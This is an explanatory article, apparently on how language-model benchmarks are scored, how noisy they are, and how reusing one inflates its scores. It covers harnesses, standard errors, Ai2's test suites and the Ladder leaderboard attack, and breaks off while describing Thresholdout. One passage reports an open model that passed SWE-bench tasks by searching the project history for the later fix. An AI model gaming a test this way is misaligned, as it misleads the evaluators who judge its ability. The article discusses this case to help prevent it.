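# Internal and External Evaluation of Language Models: Tests for Improving, Comparing and Releasing Them

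## What a test score is, and the three uses made of it

Language models are programs that continue a text. The companies and institutes that build them measure their abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how benchmarks have spread from research into marketing and regulation. Internal evaluation consists of tests that developers run on their own models mainly to guide their work. External evaluation compares models across developers, and either a developer or a third party may run it.

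### From question to score

The simplest tests consist of multiple-choice questions. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The tester's software creates a prompt by putting each question in a template that tells the model what form its answer should take. The model processes the prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. If a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most likely token, while higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. A grader, in this case a few lines of code, finds the letter in the model's answer and records 1 if it matches the key or 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average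 of these marks.

Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guidebook from a team at Hugging Face, explains that testers can instead skip drawing tokens and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four options. This suits models early in training, which cannot yet write a usable answer. Two testers can therefore put the same questions to the same model and measure somewhat different things.

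It helps to write the score as a function of everything that goes into it:

*S = f(W, P, T, H, E, C, G, D)*

Here *W* is the model's weights, the numbers set in training; *P* is the prompt; *T* is the sampling settings, such as temperature; *H* is the harness, the software around the model, with its tools, context handling and limits; *E* is the serving software that runs the model; *C* is the hardware; *G* is the grader; and *D* is the set of items. The score *S* also varies somewhat between runs of the same test on the same model, because the software draws tokens at random. This variation is called run-to-run noise.

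### One coding task, input by input

Tests of agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, involve all of these inputs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents 642 programming tasks from open-source projects. In one task, the model has to extend *vuls*, a program that scans computers for security flaws, so that it lists the applications installed on a Mac.

The item consists of a written instruction, a container image (a packaged copy of the project's code from just before the change, with the software it needs) and tests the model cannot see. The harness opens the container and sends the model the instruction, standing directions and a list of tools. Some harnesses offer only a command line, while others add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The serving software runs the model's weights on graphics processors and produces a reply under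 the chosen sampling settings, which here include an effort level for the model's reasoning. The harness runs the command from the reply in the container, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model stops or 50 minutes have passed.

The grader then applies the model's changes to a fresh copy of the container and runs the hidden tests. The mark is 1 if the tests that failed before the change now pass and the listed tests that passed before still pass. Otherwise it is 0.

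One hidden test for *vuls* involves an application stored as "Sample.app" whose internal name is unreadable, and it passes only if the program lists "Sample". In the benchmark's earlier version, the instruction didn't say to remove the ".app" suffix. Models followed a reasonable reading, kept "Sample.app" or an error text, and failed every time. Dan and colleagues corrected the instruction without changing the test, and all five systems they then ran solved the task, so the earlier failures were due to the instruction's wording.

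### How far the inputs move a score

For short question-and-answer tests, the prompt and the temperature now matter little. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compares four software libraries for GPQA-Diamond. Each uses a different prompt template, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied these settings for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as it varied when the settings stayed the same.

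Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects a score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro under a standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, while six leading models under the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. Zhang and colleagues write the score as *B(M, H)*, where *M* is the model and *H* the harness, and argue that it is well defined only for the two together.

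Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reply that most such comparisons rest on a single run of each pairing. They tested seven models with three widely used harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as repeating the run did. There were exceptions. With one model, the harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points, and with a different model it led another harness by 14. Liu and Han's design is better at separating a harness effect from chance, but their three harnesses are all mature products, and a crude harness can lower scores far more. In a 2026 lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Nathan Lambert cites one environment of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-made one. A reader who doesn't know the harness therefore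 can't tell whether it raised or lowered the score, or by how much.

Serving software matters mostly when it has faults. Lambert reports that three bugs in vLLM, a common serving program, kept the model Kimi K2's rate of successful tool calls below 20%. Fixing them raised the rate to 99.9% with the same weights.

Hardware can change a test score through the computing resources available during the test and through rounding on graphics processors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that varied only the containers' memory and processing limits, keeping the same Claude model, harness and tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0). The score was 6 points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard packages. This worked with ample memory, but with little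 memory the container crashed before they had written any of the solution. Graphics processors add numbers in a different order depending on the chip and batch size, which changes the rounding. This can change a token, and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and batch configurations, even with random sampling turned off.

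Graders make mistakes as well. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the answer key had "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because the harness also changed, the whole gain cannot be attributed to correcting the grader.

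Two scores reported under the same test name can also be averages over different sets of questions. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 of the 731 tasks in the earlier SWE-Bench Pro, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models.

### Training, development and held-out data

Developers use data in three roles. The model learns its weights from training data. While building the model, the developer checks its scores on the test items in a development set, for instance to choose a mix of training data or a checkpoint (a saved state of the weights). The developer checks scores on a held-out set only after making these choices.

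Hillclimbing means improving a model in steps, keeping the changes that raise its scores on chosen benchmarks. A development set is meant for this use, but its scores lose value as evidence because the developer has selected changes that suit those particular items. If a gain does not carry over to new items of the same kind, the developer has overfitted to the benchmark. Contamination is a separate fault, in which test items or close copies of them have entered the training data.

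Few developers say which benchmarks played which role. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which builds the open OLMo models, is an exception. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists development and held-out benchmarks separately. Ai2 did not run the held-out benchmarks on its own models before release, and it found that gains on the development benchmarks largely carried over to them. For the next generation, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 assembled a suite of 43 tasks for its base models and set aside four benchmarks, each matching one broad ability it was training for.

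Whether test items are held out depends on how a developer used them. Ai2 points out that another developer may have built its model using benchmarks that Ai2 held out.

### Three uses and what each demands

Developers most often need scores to choose between versions of one model. The Open Evals guidebook describes the routine as changing one thing, training, testing and comparing the result with a baseline. Such tests have to be cheap and quick, with little noise because the differences are often small. The conditions have to stay fixed, but they need not be ideal. In the notation above, the developer compares *f(W₁, …)* with *f(W₂, …)* while everything after the weights stays the same, so a mediocre prompt usually does little harm. It distorts the comparison only if it suits one version better.

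Comparing models from different developers requires equal conditions, but it is not obvious what counts as equal. One option is to run every model in the same plain harness, but this can understate what a model can do because, as Lambert notes, developers train their leading models in their own harnesses. The other is to give each model its best setup, but the test is then unequal if some models get more elicitation, which is the effort spent on prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance. One table of results can seldom both compare models and show how far current ability reaches. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for the first purpose and leading products such as Claude Code for the second.

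A test used to decide on release must be relevant to real use and to harm. A developer may set a release gate, a test result that a model must reach, or must not exceed, before it ships. Some gates concern quality. Anthropic, for example, recommends regression tests, made of tasks that the system already handles, on which the pass rate should stay close to 100%. Even a precise score is of little help if the tasks differ from the work that users bring. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests asked for code in a single attempt and missed the model's gains on longer tasks. For dangerous abilities, the more serious error is to underestimate the model, since weak elicitation yields a low score that a developer may mistake for a sign of safety. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks will also help to decide which general-purpose models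 count as posing systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

### Who runs the test, who sees the items, who knows the procedure

Discussions of trust in scores often run together three separate matters. A developer or a third party may run the test. The items may be public or private. And the tester may or may not disclose the procedure, meaning the other inputs to the function. The combinations that matter most are these:

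| Who runs it | Items | Procedure | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Public | Largely undisclosed | A closed model's mathematics score in its launch announcement | The questions, but not how the developer got the number |
| Developer | Public | Disclosed | Ai2's results for OLMo 2, with standardised prompts | Nearly everything, by running the test again |
| Developer | Private | Undisclosed in detail | Anthropic's tests of when Claude should search the web | Very little |
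| Third party | Public | Disclosed | Epoch AI's own runs of GPQA-Diamond | Nearly everything |
| Third party | Private | Disclosed | A private coding suite whose owner publishes its settings | The method, but not the questions |

A self-reported score, which a developer publishes for its own model, can still be accurate. Epoch AI compared self-reported GPQA scores with its own runs and found that most developers' figures agreed closely. Results on public items can still be hard to reproduce. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, notes that published tables often omit the generation settings or scatter them across papers, log files and code. Private items protect against contamination, which is why *Harness or Model?* (2026) uses a private suite to study harnesses. However, outsiders cannot inspect private items for errors like the one in the *vuls* task.

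### Lambert's argument

In the *Evaluation* chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, treats the first row of the table as the central problem. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's judgements of their answers.) He argues that developers build their test suites to serve their own training decisions. They revise public benchmarks, build or buy private ones, and use prompts and configurations that differ between companies and that they regard as sensitive. In the lecture, he says a leading developer tries to raise its scores on about 50 benchmarks and reports the public ones at the end. Outsiders receive the resulting numbers, "but not all the inputs to that function". He advises readers to treat two models with slightly different announced scores as equal, and to run their own tests if they have an important decision to make.

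He does not allege bad faith, and he credits the technical teams with good intentions. His evidence is uneven. He presents the claim that companies use custom prompts for important benchmarks partly as rumour, but his figures for noise come from measurements on the Olmo 3 project. Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA suggests that undisclosed settings have a limited effect on scores for short questions. His argument is stronger for agent tests, where the harness, the container limits and the grader have each moved scores by more than the usual gap between leading models.

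Anyone with enough money can rerun a public test and choose those inputs themselves. A rerun cannot show whether the developer consulted the benchmark while building the model. Outsiders can look for signs of this in the scores, but only the developer can answer directly, as Ai2 did.

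## How developers build tests that can tell two versions apart

When two versions of a model are compared, their scores often differ by only a point or two, and developers must decide whether the new version is better or the difference is due to chance. A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. In the RLHF Book, Lambert argues that greater power is the main benefit of refining internal tests. With less noise in the scores they care about, developers make better decisions about training.

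### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Suppose a model would answer a proportion *p* of that larger set correctly. Its mark on a randomly chosen item is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the average mark is *p*. Squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the average squared mark is also *p*, and the variance of one mark is *p − p²*, or *p(1 − p)*. The variances of independent marks add up, so the sum of *n* marks has variance *np(1 − p)*. The score is this sum divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n²*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and *p*:

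*SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)*

With 500 items and *p* = 60%, the standard error is √(0.24/500), or about 2.2 points. About 95% of measured scores would fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, or 4.3 points. If developers test two versions on separate sets of 500 items, the variances add again and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so a 2-point lead is very weak evidence that one version is better.

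The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several questions about it. Miller, who works at Anthropic, accounted for this grouping in results from the company's models and found that the standard error on DROP was three times as large as the simple formula gives. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large.

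Many testers leave out error bars or make them too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found the standard errors from typical testing software to be 40 to 60% smaller than they should be.

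### Comparing versions on the same items

A developer can measure the difference between two versions much more precisely by giving both the same items and comparing their marks item by item. Suppose that, on 50 of the 500 items, only one version is right, with the new version right on 30 and the old version on 20. The new version then leads by 2 points. The new version's mark minus the old version's is +1 on 6% of items, −1 on 4% and 0 on the rest. This difference has an average of 0.02 and an average square of 0.10, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.02², or 0.0996. The standard error of the lead is therefore √(0.0996/500), or about 1.4 points, compared with 3.1 when each version gets a separate set of items. With separate sets, the developer would need nearly five times as many items to get the same precision.

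A 2-point lead on 500 items isn't enough to show that the new version is better. Such a lead could come from the new version being right on 30 of the 50 items where only one version is right, and two equally good versions would split those items at least that unevenly about one time in five. If the new version really is 2 points better, a paired test of this size will detect the difference at the usual 95% confidence level only about 29% of the time, and an unpaired test about 10% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, a common target in other sciences, would take about 1,950 paired items.

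Miller gives a general formula for the paired standard error:

*SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)*

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' marks, which is about 0.79 in the example. Pairing helps whenever the models tend to do badly on the same items. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, and the correlation between two versions of one model is probably higher than most. To use the formula, a tester needs either the marks on each item or the correlation. A developer has both for its own versions, but someone comparing two companies' announcements usually has only the averages and has to use the wider margin.

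### Noise from the items and noise from the run

A score would change if the tester drew different items, and it would also change if the model took the same items again. Miller separates these two sources by writing the mark on item *i* as *s_i = x_i + ε_i*, where *x_i* is the model's long-run success rate on that item and *ε_i* is the luck of a single answer. The variance of the score is then

*Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n*

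The first term measures how much success rates vary from item to item, and the second is the average variance of a single answer to a given item. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6, so two thirds of the total variance comes from variation between runs. A developer can reduce that part by having the model answer each item several times and averaging the marks. Averaging two answers per item cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are averaged, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of items.

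Which noise matters depends on what the developer wants to know. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that if the developer cares only about the particular questions in the test, only run-to-run noise matters. Usually the questions stand for a wider ability, so the noise from choosing them matters too. Pairing removes much of the noise from the questions, and repeated answers reduce run-to-run noise, so the two methods work well together. According to the same paper, pairing can let developers detect differences several times smaller than they could without it.

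The earlier example assumed fairly little run-to-run noise. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, are identical for both versions, and each version answers each item once, their results will differ on a third of the items by chance. The paired standard error on 500 items is then 2.6 points rather than 1.4. With four answers per item from each version, it falls to 1.3.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run-to-run noise. At that setting, a model that had been right 51% of the time on a true-or-false item would always be right, and one that had been right 49% of the time would always be wrong. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this raises the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, but repeated answers can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change, rising from 67% to 75%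 if success rates are spread evenly from one third to 1. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, Miller recommends scoring each item by the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which removes run-to-run noise without repeated answers.

### How much scores vary between runs

Ai2 measured this variation while building Olmo 3. It ran each test three times on 14 models, some its own and some from other developers, and calculated the standard deviation of each model's three scores. The table shows the average of these standard deviations across the models, along with the number of answers per item in Ai2's standard settings. *Olmo 3* sometimes calls these figures variances, but the method it describes produces standard deviations, and the RLHF Book labels them as standard deviations.

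| Benchmark | What it tests | Answers averaged per item | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Science questions | 1 | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval | Chat answers, graded by another model | 1 | 1.24 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 1 | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 1 | 0.56 |
| Omega | Mathematics | 1 | 0.56 |
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 32 | 0.54 |
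| HumanEvalPlus | Short programs | 10 | 0.46 |
| AGIEval | Exam questions | 1 | 0.43 |
| BigBenchHard | Varied reasoning tasks | 1 | 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 10 | 0.29 |
| MBPPPlus | Short programs | 10 | 0.27 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 1 | 0.25 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 1 | 0.22 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 1 | 0.16 |

The standard deviation of the difference between two runs' scores is √2 times that of either score. On GPQA it is 2.1 points, so two equally good versions can end up 4 points apart. On MMLU it is 0.6 points. Lambert's rule of thumb is that a gap of about one point between two announcements is noise, but on GPQA chance alone would often produce a larger gap.

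These figures don't include the noise from the choice of items, which can be much larger. Averaging 32 answers to each AIME 2024 problem makes the score repeatable, but the test's 30 problems are still a small sample of contest mathematics. If success rates on the problems were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the choice of problems alone would give a standard error of about 5 points.

Averaging *K* runs divides run-to-run noise by √*K*, so halving the noise takes four times as many runs. LiveCodeBench has few problems and takes little compute, so Ai2 ran it ten times for each model, which turned it from one of the noisy tests into one of the most stable. Doing this for every test would take a lot of compute. Testing already took 10 to 20% of the computing budget while Ai2 was developing its training method on models with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights), partly because reasoning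 models write long answers. Agent tests cost even more. Lambert cites an estimate by Florian Brand that a thorough run of a modern suite can cost over $100,000.

### Whether small models predict large ones

Two models trained on the same data with the same settings will differ if they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order, and running a test again doesn't remove this difference. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *DataDecide* that this randomness in training can give scores a standard deviation of up to 2 points in models with 1 billion parameters.

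Training a full-size model on every candidate collection of text is too expensive, so developers usually train a small model on each and choose the collection that gives the best score. To find out how often this works, Magnusson and colleagues at Ai2 trained 1,050 models, using 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds (which fix the starting weights and data order). They ranked the collections by the largest models' average scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Then, for each of the 300 possible pairs, they checked whether the collection that scored higher with the largest models also scored higher with the small ones.

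Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each model took only about 2% of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter model. That is good accuracy for so little computation, but it still means about 60 wrong choices out of 300. The measure gives every pair equal weight, so a serious mistake counts the same as a wrong choice between two nearly equal collections.

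The developer can also fit a curve, called a scaling law, to results from several small sizes and extend it to the target size. In principle, such a curve can predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none made better choices than a ranking at one size for the same amount of computation. The choice of benchmark mattered much more. Very small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, even models close to the target size were little help.

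In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to identify the useful benchmarks in advance that takes little computation. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores on a benchmark among models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. The score of a model with 1 billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.

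Developers already save checkpoints during training, so measuring the noise between them requires no extra training. But this noise is only a proxy for the random variation between whole training runs. To test the proxy, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Across benchmarks, noise between checkpoints closely tracked noise between these models.

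Neither signal nor noise alone predicted which benchmarks would lead to correct choices. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, has little noise, but models score so close together that it still separates them poorly. The ratio of signal to noise was a much better predictor, and its correlation with the share of correct choices was 0.79.

Heineman and colleagues then tried three ways of improving the ratio. First, they dropped noisy parts of a benchmark. Using only the best 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects raised the share of correct choices by 2.6 points, even though it left far fewer questions. They also suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of poor-quality questions, but the evidence is weak. Of the 20 subjects with the most errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, and about seven would be there by chance. Second, they averaged a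 model's scores over several checkpoints, which raised the share of correct choices on a 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%.

The third had the largest effect. They measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong. The measure, in bits per byte, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability divided by the length of the answer in bytes. If a model gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1/16, the result is 1 bit per byte. If training raises the probability to 1/4, the result falls to 0.5, which shows progress even though the model will still usually answer wrongly. With this measure, comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better training collection 95.3% of the time on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, compared with 68.3% under ordinary marking. On MATH, the share rose from 51%, no better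 than guessing, to 90%.

Magnusson and colleagues also found that probabilities from small models could predict which larger models would write more correct programs. On two mathematics benchmarks, however, they could predict only the larger models' probabilities, not which larger models would get more answers right. The 90% for MATH probably reflects the easier task of predicting probabilities. The largest models in the study had only 1 billion parameters, so the results don't establish whether the rankings hold for the far larger models that companies sell.

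### How Ai2 built OlmoBaseEval

Ai2 applied these findings in OlmoBaseEval, its suite of 43 tasks for base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet to follow instructions. It started with the abilities it wanted to improve, including science and medical knowledge, mathematics and programming. Developers usually change the training data to improve a whole ability, such as programming, so Ai2 wanted an average over several related tests rather than a single score that might change by chance.

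To form the groups, it collected 23,000 scores from 70 openly available models. It treated two tests as similar if they ranked the models in a similar order, and a clustering program merged the most similar ones step by step. Ai2 then moved a few tests by hand so that each group had a single format. The result was six groups:

- multiple-choice questions in science and technology
- multiple-choice questions in other subjects
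- questions with short written answers
- mathematics
- programming
- filling gaps in code

Next, Ai2 checked how large a model must be for each test to become informative. Its largest routine experiments used models with 1 billion parameters, which still fail nearly all the mathematics and programming problems, so it made two suites. The easy suite measures bits per byte on correct answers and human-written solutions, and can distinguish between models with as few as 190 million parameters. The main suite mostly marks answers right or wrong, and Ai2 used it for the later stages of training. Ai2 confirmed that the two suites tend to rank models in the same order.

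Ai2 also calculated signal and noise for each test, using the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and ten models from other developers. As a result, it replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they were available. It dropped BoolQ because models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no. Ai2 cared about what CruxEval measured, which is whether a model can work out what a piece of code will output or what input it needs, but the test was too noisy to include in the programming average, so it was reported separately. Where Ai2 generated many answers per question, it limited the number so that each task would take a 7-billion-parameter model less than 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

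Ai2 used the easy suite to help choose the training data for Olmo 3. It trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources. It tested each model on the suite, fitted a formula for each task that predicted the score from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. Ai2 then trained 1-billion-parameter models to compare the chosen mixture with the sources in their natural proportions. The chosen mixture reduced bits per byte from 0.719 to 0.617 on mathematics and from 0.592 to 0.489 on programming. Ai2 measured these gains on the same suite that guided the search, so they can't show how well the mixture works on other tests.

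### What is known about frontier developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their internal suites in this detail, and much of what outsiders know comes from Lambert. He gives no source for his figure of about 50 priority benchmarks or his statement about private tests, so both rest on his word. MATH and GSM8K, two mathematics benchmarks, come with high-quality training questions. Lambert argues that a developer may reasonably train on either benchmark's training questions if it doesn't use that benchmark to track progress.

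Some other practices are publicly documented. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a revised version of a public programming benchmark. Lambert also points to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which describes predicting a large model's loss from smaller ones. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Like bits per byte, it has the advantage of improving gradually, even while a model still gets every hard question wrong. Developers often keep the texts they use for these predictions private.

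Developers also compare versions by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Early Anthropic papers, including the one on Constitutional AI (the company's method for training a model with written principles), turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. Lambert says developers can also run A/B tests, in which they serve two versions to different users and compare the results. Human preferences are noisy, and developers need about 2,400 independent votes to distinguish a 52% win rate from an even split at the 95% confidence level. A company with millions of users can collect that many quickly.

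Anthropic's published methods for testing agents include regression tests, which it recommends keeping close to a 100% pass rate. These tests are useful partly because the standard error is smaller at a high pass rate, which makes a small drop easier to notice. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points at a 98% pass rate, compared with 4.9 at 60%. But a test with a 98% pass rate has almost no room to show an improvement, so the developer needs harder tasks to choose between two good versions.

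The time limit in an agent test can also affect which version scores higher, even when it is the same for both. Lambert reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 6 to 15 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when it had three to five times as long for each task. Under a tight limit, a slower version may score lower than a faster one even if it would solve more problems with enough time. Developers therefore have to choose time limits that match how people will use the model.

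Running a test more times doesn't help if an agent passes without doing the task. In 24% of its attempts at SWE-bench, one open model searched the project's history for the later change that fixed the bug. To prevent this, Lambert recommends removing access to everything the task doesn't require and running the final tests in a separate container. A second model can also monitor the first, though this is expensive.

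## How repeated use of one benchmark inflates its score

A standard error estimates how much one version's score varies by chance. But developers usually test many versions and keep the one with the highest score. That version may well be good, but chance has probably also raised its score, so the score tends to be too high. This happens even if nobody has made a mistake or trained on the test.

### Choosing the highest of many scores

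Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 500 items each, and every version would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 percentage points. Some versions will score above 70% and some below, and the developer picks the one with the highest score.

To find how high the top score will be on average, measure each score in standard errors from the true value and treat it as a draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve). Let Φ(x) be the probability that one draw falls below *x*. If the draws are independent, the probability that all *N* of them fall below *x* is Φ(x) multiplied by itself *N* times. From this it follows that the highest draw has the average

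*E[max] = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx*

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at *x*. For 20 versions the result is 1.87. The winner's score is therefore 1.87 × 2.05, or about 3.8 points, too high on average. It comes out at 73.8%, and on 500 new items the same version would average 70% again.

| Equally good versions | Expected highest score, in standard errors above the truth | Inflation on 500 items (points) |
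|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.6 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, *N*. It never exceeds √(2 ln *N*) standard errors, and going from 20 versions to 1,000 less than doubles it. The same arithmetic applies when a company enters several private variants in a public ranking such as Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best.

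In practice the versions differ, so choosing the highest score is still a sensible way to find a good one. Suppose their true abilities vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2.05 points, the same as the standard error. The highest of 20 scores would then average about 75.4%, and the version that earned it would have a true ability of about 72.7%. The measured gain would be about 5.4 points, twice the true gain of 2.7.

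So far each version's luck has been separate from the others', as if each had its own 500 items. Versions of one model usually take the same test and make many of the same mistakes. If the items happen to be easy for one version, they are probably easy for the rest, and this shared luck moves all the scores together without affecting which is highest. Let *r* be the correlation between any two versions' marks. The part of the variance that is separate for each version is then 1 − *r*, so

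*inflation = SE × √(1 − r) × E[max]*

In the earlier example, two versions had marks that differed on 10% of items, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.79. At that correlation, the inflation for 20 versions falls from 3.8 points to 1.8. The luck the versions share still makes their scores inaccurate, but it is as likely to lower them as to raise them.

### When each choice depends on earlier scores

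In these examples, all the versions existed before the developer saw any scores. A developer who is hillclimbing uses the scores to build the next version, then tests it on the same items. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and in the worst case it inflates scores much faster.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out the standard result for versions chosen in advance. The probability that at least one of *k* scores on *n* items is off by more than ε satisfies

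*P(some error > ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)*

The exponential limits the chance of a large error for one version, and the factor *k* comes from adding up the chances for all *k* versions. With 500 items and 95% confidence, the largest error is at most 8.2 points among 20 versions and at most 10.3 points among 1,000. This limit on the error grows in proportion to √(log *k*/*n*).

The calculation assumes that each version would have been the same whatever items the test contained. With adaptive reuse, different items would have produced different early scores, and the developer would have built different later versions. The sum must therefore include every version the developer might have built. A test with *n* items has *n* + 1 possible scores, so after *k* − 1 tests there can be as many as (*n* + 1)^(*k*−1) different sequences of scores. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to *k*, so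 the limit on the error grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*).

Blum and Hardt show that errors of this size can really occur, using a participant who knows nothing about the subject. The test consists of *n* yes-or-no questions with a hidden answer key, and the participant does the following:

1. Fill in *k* answer sheets by flipping coins, submit them and note their scores.
2. Keep the sheets that scored at least 50%.
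3. Make a final sheet by taking the majority answer among the kept sheets on each question.

On a test of 500 questions, the coin-flip sheets kept for scoring above 50% average about 51.8%. Each contains only a little information about the answer key, but the majority vote combines the information from all of them. The table compares the calculated scores of the final sheet and the best random sheet.

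| Random sheets submitted | Score of the best random sheet | Score of the majority vote | True ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 57% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 79% | 50% |

Choosing the best answer sheet soon stops raising the score, while taking a majority vote keeps raising it. Only the final sheet depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause the faster growth.

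Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack on the rules of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle ranks entries on a public leaderboard using one part of the test items, then decides the winners using the rest. The simulation used 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 of them for the public leaderboard, and the participant didn't know which 4,000. The final sheet scored far above 50% on the public part and close to 50% on the other 8,000. Kaggle rounds its scores to five decimal places, which is much too fine to hide the information the attack uses.

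A developer who tries many small changes separately, keeps the ones that raised the score and combines them follows a similar procedure. But real changes to a model are rarely as uninformed as coin flips, and some improve it. The square-root growth describes how bad the inflation can get if none of the changes improve the model.

### Thresholdout

The safest remedy is to collect new test items for every decision, but the number of items then grows in proportion to the number of decisions. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) presented Thresholdout, an algorithm intended to make it safe to reuse the same items.

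Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group of people while revealing very little about any one of them. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*^ε. In Thresholdout, each test item is treated like one person's record. If the answers a developer receives hardly depend on any single item, the developer can't tailor a model to the particular items in the test.

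The analyst has full access to a training set but can reach the reserved items, which Dwork and colleagues call the holdout set, only through the algorithm. It works as follows:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a new model.
2. The algorithm calculates the average on both the training set and the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, plus some random noise, it returns the training average.
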